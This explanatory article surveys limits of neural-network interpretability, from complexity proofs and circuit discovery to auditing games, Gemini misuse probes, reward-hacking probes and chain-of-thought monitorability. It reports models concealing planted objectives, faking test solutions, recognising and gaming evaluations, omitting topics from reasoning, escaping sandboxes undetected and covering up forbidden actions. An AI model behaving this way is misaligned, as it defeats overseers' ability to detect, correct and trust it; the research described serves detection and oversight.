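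Several researchers remain unconvinced. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay was little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition and is now at Google DeepMind, found it interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports his view that the essay stretches the word "readable" too far. Cammarata has agreed that some readers took his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

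A further objection concerns which inputs researchers study. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that one of the original reasons for reverse engineering was to anticipate harmful behaviour that nobody had yet seen. A description of a neuron can be right about ordinary text but miss what the neuron does in a rare situation. Tigges and colleagues themselves found a neuron for Colorado with a rare second role involving tornadoes, and they accept that some neurons have several meanings.

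### How much of a large model researchers can explain

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, responding to Cammarata's essay, estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings. This is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, which is the share of neurons whose function someone can describe. Hilton's figure refers to the computation as a whole, which has no agreed unit of measurement, so it is best read as an expert's judgement that the share is tiny.

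Lindsey and colleagues traced how a model answered individual short prompts. They said the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only part of what the model did. Each successful tracing explains one answer rather than the model's general ability to add, translate or write code.

Knowing what both hidden units do is enough to predict every decision of the lender's second network, which has one unit per rule. A language model's answer depends on how strongly hundreds of thousands of neurons act and how their effects combine, so it can't be predicted just from knowing what most of them do. The clock formula can replace the final scores of the network that learned modular addition and give slightly better answers. Nobody has produced a comparable formula for a large language model, and the largest Gemma 3 model has about 120,000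 times as many weights as the modular addition network.

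## Proofs about the limits of explanation

Better methods may explain more of what large networks do, but proofs can show what no method could achieve. Some proofs concern how much computing it takes to find an explanation. Others show that several conflicting explanations can pass the same tests, a problem that faster computers would not solve.

### What a complexity result says

Complexity theory classifies problems by how quickly computing time grows with their size. A problem counts as tractable if some method always solves it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size, such as *n*². A method that has to try every combination of *n* yes-or-no facts needs 2ⁿ steps. Going from 30 facts to 60 raises *n*² from 900 to 3,600, but it raises 2ⁿ from about a billion to about 10¹⁸.

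Many important problems are NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed answer to such a problem quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. A fast method for any one of them would yield fast methods for them all, and most researchers believe none exists.

Explaining a neural network can be hard because networks can perform logical operations. A unit that computes max(0, 1 − x) acts as "not", and one that computes max(0, x + y − 1) acts as "and". Someone could therefore build a network that approves an applicant only if the applicant's details solve a logic puzzle with hundreds of conditions. To tell whether any change would turn a refusal into an approval, a researcher would have to find out whether the puzzle has a solution. A fast method that worked on every network would also solve every such puzzle quickly.

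This reasoning applies to the worst case. Training may never produce a network with a difficult puzzle hidden in it, and a proof about all networks doesn't show that any particular one is hard to explain. The reasoning also matters little for networks with few possible inputs, such as the one that learned modular addition.

### Comparing readable models with networks

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, used this theory to test the common belief that some types of model are easier to interpret than others. They compared three types. A decision diagram is like a decision tree, except that its branches can rejoin, and here no question appears twice on one path. A linear classifier adds up weights and compares the total with a cut-off. A multilayer network has hidden units, like the lender's. In the table, "easy" means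 tractable. The hardness results rest on standard assumptions such as the one about NP-complete problems.

| Question about a decision | Decision diagram | Linear classifier | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would flip it? | easy | easy | hard |
| Do these particular facts fix it, whatever the others are? | easy | easy | hard |
| What is the smallest set of facts that fixes it? | hard | easy | harder still |
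| Given some of the facts, how many of the possible cases get a yes? | easy | hard | hard |

"Harder still" means that the problem would probably remain hard even for a computer that could solve NP-complete problems instantly.

The lender's decision tree shows why the smallest change is easy to find. The tree tests first for a past default, then for a guarantor in applicants with a default and for an income in the others. Suppose it has refused someone with a past default, no guarantor and no income. The method works backwards from the ends of the branches:

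1. Give every approval a cost of 0 and rule out every refusal.
2. At the guarantor question, the applicant would have to change one fact to reach an approval, so the cost is 1.
3. At the income question, the cost is also 1.
4. At the question about defaults, staying on the applicant's own branch costs 1. Switching branches costs one change plus the 1 from the income question, or 2. The smaller number is 1.

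The applicant therefore needs only a guarantor. The method visits each question once, so a tree twice as large takes about twice as long. If the applicant had an income, both branches would require one change, and the method would rank erasing the past default equally with finding a guarantor, although only the second is possible.

Finding the smallest set of facts that guarantees a decision is harder. For an applicant with an income, a guarantor and no past default, "income and no past default" guarantees approval, but so does "income and a guarantor", a combination that appears in neither of the lender's rules and on no path through the tree. A computer can quickly check any one set by following every branch compatible with it. But there are about 30 million ways to choose 10 facts out of 30, and Barceló and colleagues proved that finding the smallest set is hard even for ordinary decision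 trees. It is easy for a linear classifier, because the computer can rank the facts by how strongly they support the decision and add them in that order until the decision is guaranteed.

Linear classifiers have a different weakness, since counting the cases they approve is as hard as counting the ways to pack a bag without exceeding a weight limit. A computer can approximate this count efficiently for a linear classifier, but probably not for a multilayer network. All four questions are easier to answer for decision diagrams than for multilayer networks, which supports the common belief, but neither of the two readable models is better overall.

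These comparisons measure time against the size of the model, and a readable model may have to be enormous. A decision tree that checks whether an odd number of 30 facts are true needs 2³⁰ endpoints, more than a billion, whereas a network can do the same with about 30 hidden units. Questions about the tree would be "easy" only relative to its size. (A decision diagram avoids the problem in this case by letting branches rejoin.)

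Barceló and colleagues also found a difference between shallow and deep networks, using a finer measure of difficulty and some further assumptions. For example, the smallest change is harder to find in networks of 36 layers than in networks of 6. They do not claim that computing time is the right definition of interpretability. They consider only single decisions, but *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) extends the approach to a model's overall logic.

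### The cost of finding circuits

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked similar questions about the inside of a multilayer network. They treated a circuit as a set of neurons that gives the same output as the whole network when the other neurons are removed.

| What to find | For known inputs | For every possible input |
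|---|---|---|
| A circuit below a given size | hard | harder still |
| A set of neurons below a given size whose removal changes the output | hard | hard |
| A set of neurons below a given size that produces another input's output when patched | hard | hard |
| A circuit of any size, with one neuron it cannot do without | easy | unknown |
| Neurons active for one list of inputs and not for another | easy | unknown |

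The hard problems remain hard even for shallow networks, and finding a circuit remains hard even when the circuit sought is small. Adolfi and colleagues also ruled out several kinds of fast approximation, including methods guaranteed to find a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one.

The fourth problem is easy because only one neuron in the circuit has to be essential. Suppose a researcher removes the neurons of a 1,000-neuron network in a fixed order. The output is right at the start and usually wrong once every neuron is gone, so at some point removing one more neuron must make it wrong. The researcher can find such a point in about ten tests by repeatedly halving the range. The neurons left just before that point form a circuit, and the next neuron to be removed is essential to it, but hundreds of the others may be unnecessary.

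Adolfi and colleagues think this explains the mixed record of automatic circuit discovery. One widely used method removes components one at a time and leaves out those whose removal barely changes the output. It runs quickly, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems in general, but it is well suited to the easier one. This would explain why some circuits contain unnecessary parts or fail on new inputs.

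The lender's network with units A and B shows how a circuit can seem more accurate than it is. Unit A alone, with the same cut-off of 1.5, gives the right decision for all four kinds of applicant with an income. A researcher who tested only those applicants would conclude that B is unnecessary. But when an applicant has a past default, a guarantor and no income, A alone gives a refusal while the full network gives an approval.

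The hard problems may still be manageable in practice. A computer can translate those that are NP-complete into standard logic puzzles, for which good solvers exist. Narrowing a question can also make it manageable. For example, to check whether an output stays the same when any subset of ten chosen neurons is removed, a computer needs to test at most 1,024 subsets. Trained networks might have some structure that makes circuits easier to find, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise.

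### Several explanations for one network

A researcher with unlimited computing power could still face a choice between explanations. Suppose we add an identical copy of the unit for "income and no past default" to the lender's other network, which has one unit per rule. Removing either copy alone changes none of the eight decisions. Two circuits then explain the decisions equally well, each containing one copy and the unit for the other rule. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, because both circuits are the same size. Someone who tested the copies separately might wrongly conclude that the network uses neither.

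*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes this situation as overdetermination, in which several mechanisms are each enough to produce the same behaviour. It reports that exhaustive studies of toy networks found many incompatible explanations, even for networks with random weights. Many incompatible circuits remained when researchers kept only the faithful ones with no unnecessary parts. Explanations can disagree about which algorithm a network uses as well as where it is located, because several algorithms may pass the same tests on one network and a single algorithm may fit several different parts of it.

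More varied interventions can help with overdetermination. In the example, removing both copies at once changes the decision for applicants who have an income and no past default, which shows that the network relies on the pair. When a probe or another purely predictive method allows too many explanations, the remedy is to restrict which explanations count. If several explanations still fit after both steps, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them instead of picking one.

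### Matching any algorithm to any network

Researchers often test whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm by patching the network, making the corresponding change in the algorithm, and checking whether the two still give the same output. The network usually has no units dedicated to the result of a single step in the algorithm, so they first convert the layer's activations to new coordinates, usually with a linear map such as a rotation, then patch them there and convert back.

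Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test means nothing if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated. Under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that performs it:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
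3. In every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

If the activations still identify the input, a complicated enough translation can compute what the algorithm would have computed and store the result in a separate coordinate. After the swap, it can produce an activation vector that makes the network output the algorithm's answer. The translation therefore performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network, much as a large probe can learn a task by itself. Sutter and colleagues showed that the second assumption almost always holds for transformers with random weights, if rounding is ignored, but they accept that the third can fail.

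Their experiments went further than the theorem, because the match succeeded even on networks that could not do the task. In one, a language model had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name, "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA and answers accordingly. Only the two largest models tested had learned the task. Yet with a non-linear translation, the algorithm matched models with random weights in 100% of the swaps. In the largest model, which began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, a powerful enough translation gave nearly perfect matches throughout training. With a linear translation, the match followed the model's performance much more closely.

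A proof that a perfect translation exists doesn't mean that researchers can find it or that it will work on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the learned translation did badly on the new names. In another task, no translation they trained matched one of the proposed algorithms in much more than half the swaps, probably because even the non-linear one was too small.

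### Restricting the translation

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept that a claim about which algorithm a network carries out is incomplete unless it specifies which translations are allowed. If those translations are suitably restricted, the claim can be false, so testing it is informative. They describe a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, as when both pairs match or neither does. The proposed algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. Nobody could find groups of neurons that corresponded to these steps, but rotating the activations of a layer revealed the steps.

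Sutter and colleagues agree that their theorem does not apply to linear translations. They object that linearity is an assumption about how networks encode information, and that the patching test cannot justify this assumption. A linear translation could miss steps that the network carries out but encodes non-linearly. However, Geiger and colleagues point out that as of 2025 nobody had found a language model, trained in the usual way, that encodes a step of an algorithm non-linearly. A linear restriction is therefore a reasonable starting point for language models, although a failed match could mean that the restriction is wrong.

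Even a restricted translation may not be unique. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) restricts translations to linear maps that cannot lengthen a vector, but notes that several can still connect the same network and algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement between a network and an algorithm under every corresponding intervention does not necessarily show where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables.

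Geiger and colleagues suggest judging explanations by how well they generalise and predict. A translation that fits only the names it was trained on would fail this standard. Comparing the result with untrained networks would also have revealed the perfect matches in random models.

### What the proofs mean for rules and for networks

Explicit rules can also be hard to analyze. Finding out whether a long list of approval rules ever refuses anyone is hard in the worst case, because logic puzzles can be written as such rules. Many questions about a tree extracted from a network are easy to answer, but confirming that the tree matches the network on every input is hard in general, because the two could disagree on just one input among billions.

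The proofs affect what counts as evidence in research on a network's internal states. A researcher who finds a circuit or an algorithm that passes every test has shown that one explanation fits, but must still rule out the others. Experiments are needed to determine how often trained networks come close to the worst case, and how often rival explanations disagree about something that matters.

An explanation that matches a network exactly can be the wrong one for finding faults. Geiger and colleagues consider a network that almost carries out a simple algorithm but makes a mistake on one input. A more complicated algorithm that includes the mistake would describe the network perfectly. They suggest that the simpler description may explain more, because it lets people say that the network got something wrong.

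## Audits with known faults and monitors in use

Researchers can plant a fault in a model and score other people's attempts to find it. This kind of audit directly tests whether a method helps people catch problems. Companies also need monitors, which check a model while people are using it and raise an alarm when something looks wrong.

### Searching for a planted objective

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then had four teams investigate the model without telling them what to look for. The objective was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that grade a language model's answers during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. According to *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), teams identified the objective by inspecting features from a sparse autoencoder,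 one of several techniques used in the exercise. The project also introduced a way of questioning a model in which it writes the user's next message instead of its own reply, which may reveal something it has learned not to disclose.

The game is evidence that internal features can help people find an objective that a model conceals. It doesn't show how much the features helped, because the teams also used other techniques and could not repeat the search once they knew the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues also mention another 2025 game, in which questioning alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

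Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could compare techniques many times. They trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some versions always flattered the user, some subtly favoured Russia's interests when discussing policy, and some faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the answers the tests expected. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents describing it. The researchers then trained each model not to admit to its behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

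The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most runs it had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each audit, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right.

| Extra tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| none | 35.5% |
| a second AI model writes many openings, which the audited model continues as plain text | 58.0% |
| a second AI model sets up many conversations, and the audited model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
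| a second AI model writes the first words of many answers, which the audited model completes | 51.6% |
| summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| answers given while the tool pushes the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools all work from outside the network. Tools that read or alter activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and received the weaker training against admissions. On models with the stronger training, the agent's success rate was 3 to 4 percentage points lower with these tools than with chat alone.

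A tool can make an audit worse by misleading the agent. Models pushed towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating them. Agents could also fail to follow up useful evidence. For a model that faked programming solutions, a sparse autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats of programming competitions, which was closely related to the planted fault, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

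Internal tools made a large difference in one case. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 audits of one such model. It succeeded in 8 with a sparse autoencoder and in 14 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Two of the outside tools did slightly better, with 15. The researchers had used this model while developing their tools, so it is a favourable case for them.

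These results come from one auditing agent and one base model. Sheshadri and colleagues think that more capable agents may need less help to use a tool well. But the comparison shows that a tool can display the right evidence without improving the audit, so a tool should be judged by what an auditor achieves with it.

### When a model explains its own rule

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, suspected that internal tools sometimes get credit for information that a simple question would have revealed. They trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules, much like the lender's. Each case had ten facts, and each rule used one to four of them. In one scenario the model decided whether to violate a safety policy, and its rule might depend on the level of oversight, whether logging was on, and the estimated risk.

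A third of the models also learned to explain their decisions correctly. Another third learned to give confident explanations that cited facts the rule never used, and the rest learned no explanations. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict its decisions in 90 other cases.

When the explanations were correct, asking for them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they were missing or misleading, tools that measure how strongly each fact influences the output raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that most internal tools mainly showed which facts were in the input, which the agent could already read, rather than which facts decided the answer.

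They also proved a limit on what an internal tool can add:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X))

X is a new case, Y is the model's decision in that case, D is the list of decisions already seen, V is the model's explanation and W is the tool's output. I measures how much information W adds about Y for someone who already has X, D and V. If V states the whole rule correctly, W adds nothing and I is zero. A tool that adds information may still not help, because the formula assumes the best possible auditor. Real auditors can fail to use the information, as the agents that ignored the programming feature did.

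This was a favourable test for internal tools because the rules were short and the facts had names. Zhong and colleagues argue that methods that struggle here are unlikely to succeed in a realistic audit. Their result supports one common reason for studying a network's internals, that the network's own explanations may be misleading, but so far the benefit is small.

### Why natural faults may be different

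A planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises by itself. Researchers usually plant a fault with a short period of extra training on a narrow subject, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that this changes a small, easily read part of the network's representations. *The Model Organism Lottery* compares models trained by different methods to show the same behaviour equally strongly. Activation oracles read the behaviour much better in some of these models than in others, and no training method consistently produced the most easily read models across behaviours, tools and types of model. A success rate on one set of planted faults is therefore weak evidence of the rate on another set, and even weaker evidence of the rate on natural faults.

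*How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes stricter standards for models with planted behaviours. They should show the planted behaviour reliably and remain about as capable as the original model, and researchers should check how natural their written reasoning and activations are. In the paper's table of what earlier projects measured, Anthropic's 2025 auditing game is marked only for how often the model showed the planted behaviour.

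In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested internal tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. An AI agent read language models' responses to ordinary requests, picked out unexpected behaviour, and edited the prompts to find out what caused it. In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a line of code that adds 2 to a random whole number from 0 to 9. In 26 of 30 responses it gave a wrong range, such as 2 to 9, instead of 2 to 11. When the agent renamed the code's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", only 1 response in 30 was wrong, so the names had caused most of the errors.

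Karvonen and colleagues then showed a second agent the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and a tool that describes activations in ordinary language had all helped in earlier auditing games. In this test, none of them improved the predictions compared with reading the conversation alone. This was true for both audited models and for all three AI models that made the predictions. The tools' outputs often included both the cause and the behaviour, but the ordinary-language descriptions explicitly connected the two for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

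This is the best evidence so far that success with planted faults may not carry over to natural ones, but it has two limits. The agent could read activations but not change them, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict. The test also covered only behaviour that someone could notice in the model's responses, so it doesn't show how well the tools would work on a hidden objective.

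False findings are another problem. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), an AI auditor examined 32 medical prediction models with planted flaws, seeing only their predictions. It found the planted flaws in 96% of runs, but it also reported many problems that a check on the model did not confirm. The unexpected relationships it noticed in the data held up in later patients no more often than those found by a simple statistical scan. A hospital that used such an auditor on a real model would have to work out which of the auditor's reports were true.

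Nobody has a complete list of a model's natural faults to score an auditor against. An auditor who finds five might have found five out of six or five out of five hundred. Planted faults don't fully solve this, because the original model also has its own faults. In Sheshadri and colleagues' benchmark, an agent that found a real problem in Llama would get no credit.

### Probes that check requests to Gemini

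Probes can serve as monitors because they need little extra compute, since the model has already computed the activations they read. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes research at Google DeepMind that led to the use of probes in public versions of Gemini. These probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which are misuse by users rather than faults in the model.

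The simplest probe scores every token and averages the scores, which fails on long prompts. Suppose a request for an attack takes up 100 tokens, each scoring 10, in a prompt of 900,000 tokens where all the others score 0. The average is only about 0.001. A probe that uses the highest score would still report 10, but any one of the 900,000 tokens could then cause a false alarm. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests takes a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens and reports the highest of these averages.

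They compared the probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model that classifies each prompt. The table shows the percentage of harmless prompts that each monitor wrongly flagged and the percentage of attacks it missed.

| Prompts | Average over all tokens | Highest token scores | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless: ordinary coding | 1.05 | 1.88 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
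| Harmless: questions about security | 11.41 | 17.45 | 6.71 | 14.09 |
| Harmless: very long coding prompts | 0.5 | 43.97 | 1.23 | 0.7 |
| Attacks: short | 13.69 | 8.35 | 8.58 | 8.58 |
| Attacks: inside very long prompts | 99.13 | 0.0 | 3.03 | 6.06 |
| Attacks: disguised as part of a story | 47.56 | 3.94 | 42.46 | 20.65 |

No monitor was best at everything. The one that caught nearly all the disguised attacks also flagged almost half of the long harmless prompts. When they set the thresholds, the researchers counted a false alarm on an ordinary request as ten times as bad as a missed attack. A company with other priorities would choose different thresholds.

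Overall, the selected probe performed nearly as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. When the probe classified the clear cases and passed the doubtful ones, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the error rate was lower than for either alone, although the margins of error were wide. The probe only has to detect attacks, so using it doesn't require understanding Gemini.

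### Why most alarms can be false

A monitor's error rates don't by themselves show how far to trust an alarm, because that also depends on how common the fault is. Suppose a monitor detects 95% of faulty cases, gives a false alarm in 1% of the others, and looks for a fault that affects one case in 10,000. In a million cases:

- 100 are faulty, and the monitor flags 95 of them.
- 999,900 are not faulty, and the monitor flags 9,999 of them.

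Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, about 0.9%, are genuine. Perfect detection would add just five genuine alarms. For half of the alarms to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

By the same calculation, if one request in 10,000 were a short attack and the rest were ordinary coding, about 1.3% of the selected Gemini probe's alarms would be genuine. Another Gemini probe, which Google's automatic design system AlphaEvolve produced, had a false-alarm rate of 0.1% on ordinary coding and missed 9.74% of short attacks, so about 8% of its alarms would be genuine.

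Checking every alarm with a second monitor can greatly reduce the number of false alarms. If the second monitor had the same error rates as the one in the example and made its mistakes independently, it would confirm about 90 of the 95 genuine alarms and only 100 of the 9,999 false ones, so nearly half of the remaining alarms would be genuine. In practice the mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because most monitors would flag some of the same harmless requests, such as a question about how a famous break-in worked.

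A larger share of a monitor's alarms are correct when the fault is common. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, which means getting a high score on a task through a shortcut that the task's designers did not want, such as stealing the answer key. Goodfire tested three leading open models on three sets of tasks and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs. At a rate of 50%, 99% of the alarms from the monitor in the example would be correct.

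Goodfire found the direction for its probes by comparing average activations on simple, artificial examples of code. To see what the direction represented, the researchers looked for ordinary texts that scored highly along it. One was about computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests rather than in normal use. This suggests that the direction is related to gaming a measurement. It is weaker evidence for the title's claim that a model "knows" it is cheating, because a probe could respond to the subject of cheating whether or not the model is cheating.

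Goodfire also reports that the probes work well beyond their training data and detect cases that another AI model misses when it reads the written reasoning. These results are promising, but they come from a company that sells interpretability tools. The rates of reward hacking are high partly because the definition is broad. It includes reasoning about hidden tests and copying remembered solutions, as well as more obvious cheating. Under a narrower definition, reward hacking would be rarer and more of the probes' alarms would be false.

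Even a small false-alarm rate produces a lot of work at the scale of current systems. Goodfire mentions that Anthropic's recent investigation of security incidents covered 481 million transcripts. A monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 4.8 million of them.

### Reading the reasoning a model writes out

Most current models write out their reasoning before answering a hard question. This text is their closest equivalent to the steps of a rule-based program, and companies often have a second AI model read it for signs of trouble. But MYCIN answered WHY from a record of the rules it had executed, whereas a language model's reasoning is more text produced by the network. A model can describe a method it did not use, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it said it had carried the 1.

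Haiku gave that account after it had answered. Reasoning written beforehand is better evidence, because the model reads its own text as it continues and may be unable to solve the problem without it. If a model has to write down a plan to carry it out, a monitor has a chance to see it. This argument weakens as models become able to do more without writing anything down.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell what it is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. The institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

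A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing out any working. These problems would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. The report also says that recent models were better at leaving a particular topic out of their written reasoning when told to, although they still had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. Because the researchers had asked for the omissions, the results show that the models can do this, but not how often they do it in normal use.

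In another test, the institute told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment meant to restrict what a program can reach. The monitor was given their actions but not their reasoning. The institute tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of its attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. These figures exclude refusals, which made up 64% of Mythos 5.2's runs. If it refused equally often in every sandbox, about 16% of all its runs in the weakest one ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught almost every escape that needed the most complicated actions.

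Written reasoning and recorded actions are still useful evidence, particularly for long and complicated tasks. But the absence of a bad plan from the text is no longer strong evidence that the model didn't have one. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports an incident during the institute's own testing in which a system did not behave as intended.

### Two laboratories change their plans

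Probes and other internal methods could recover some of the information that written reasoning no longer reveals. This is one reason two leading interpretability teams have turned from trying to explain whole networks to more immediate problems.

Google DeepMind's team announced its change of direction in December 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) wrote that "Grand goals like near-complete reverse-engineering still feel far out of reach". They thought their team could do more good by working directly on safety problems, though they did not call reverse-engineering useless or want everyone to stop. They now choose a task with a measurable result that stands in for the real goal, and they recommend trying the simplest methods on it first, such as asking the model, reading its reasoning or training a probe.

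The change came partly from the team's experience with sparse autoencoders. They had spent much of 2024 reducing the autoencoders' reconstruction error, but looking back, they could not say what a somewhat smaller error meant for understanding a model. They learned more from practical tests like the one on harmful requests, where the autoencoders performed worse than simple probes.

Their main example of the new approach is Anthropic's work on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour in a set of tests had fallen to 0% because it had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activations that represented being in a test. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. They did this without a full account of how the model worked.

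*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on 3 December 2026, describes a similar change at Anthropic. The team's main aim had been "fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models". Over the previous year, it had moved towards work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards new ways of describing what models do at different levels of detail. One reason Lindsey gives is that written reasoning has become weaker evidence, since Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more without it than earlier Claude models could. Another is that models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the company needed to find out why.

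Lindsey makes a good case that safety work needs internal methods, but that doesn't show they work. Only months earlier, Karvonen and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, had found that three such methods gave no benefit beyond reading the conversation.

Some researchers object to the change itself. In the discussion of Google DeepMind's announcement, one commenter argued that important discoveries usually come from curiosity and that nobody can predict their uses. The commenter said that Newton and Darwin could not have foreseen how their theories would change the world, and would have achieved less if they had considered only plans likely to pay off within ten years. The same commenter felt that much of the field seemed to have given up on understanding intelligence. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements, which could substantially reduce the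 risks. A third commenter welcomed the change, having been sceptical of mechanistic interpretability for years, and thought that mechanistic interpretability's failure to reach its larger goals had been foreseeable.

In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh objects that the new approach commits to neither of two aims, and tells researchers to "commit to understanding the machine or commit to moving the metric". Yogesh warns, among other things, that a tool that puts activations into words can make up thoughts the model never had. This is a problem for anyone who wants to know what the model was thinking, though someone who only wants a better score can ignore it as long as the score improves.

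The work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 offers evidence for both sides. Subtracting one direction exposed misbehaviour that the ordinary tests had missed, which is a practical success. But the subtraction only partly removed the model's ability to recognise tests, so the true rate of misbehaviour could be higher than 8%. The researchers would need to know more about how the model recognises tests to say how much higher.
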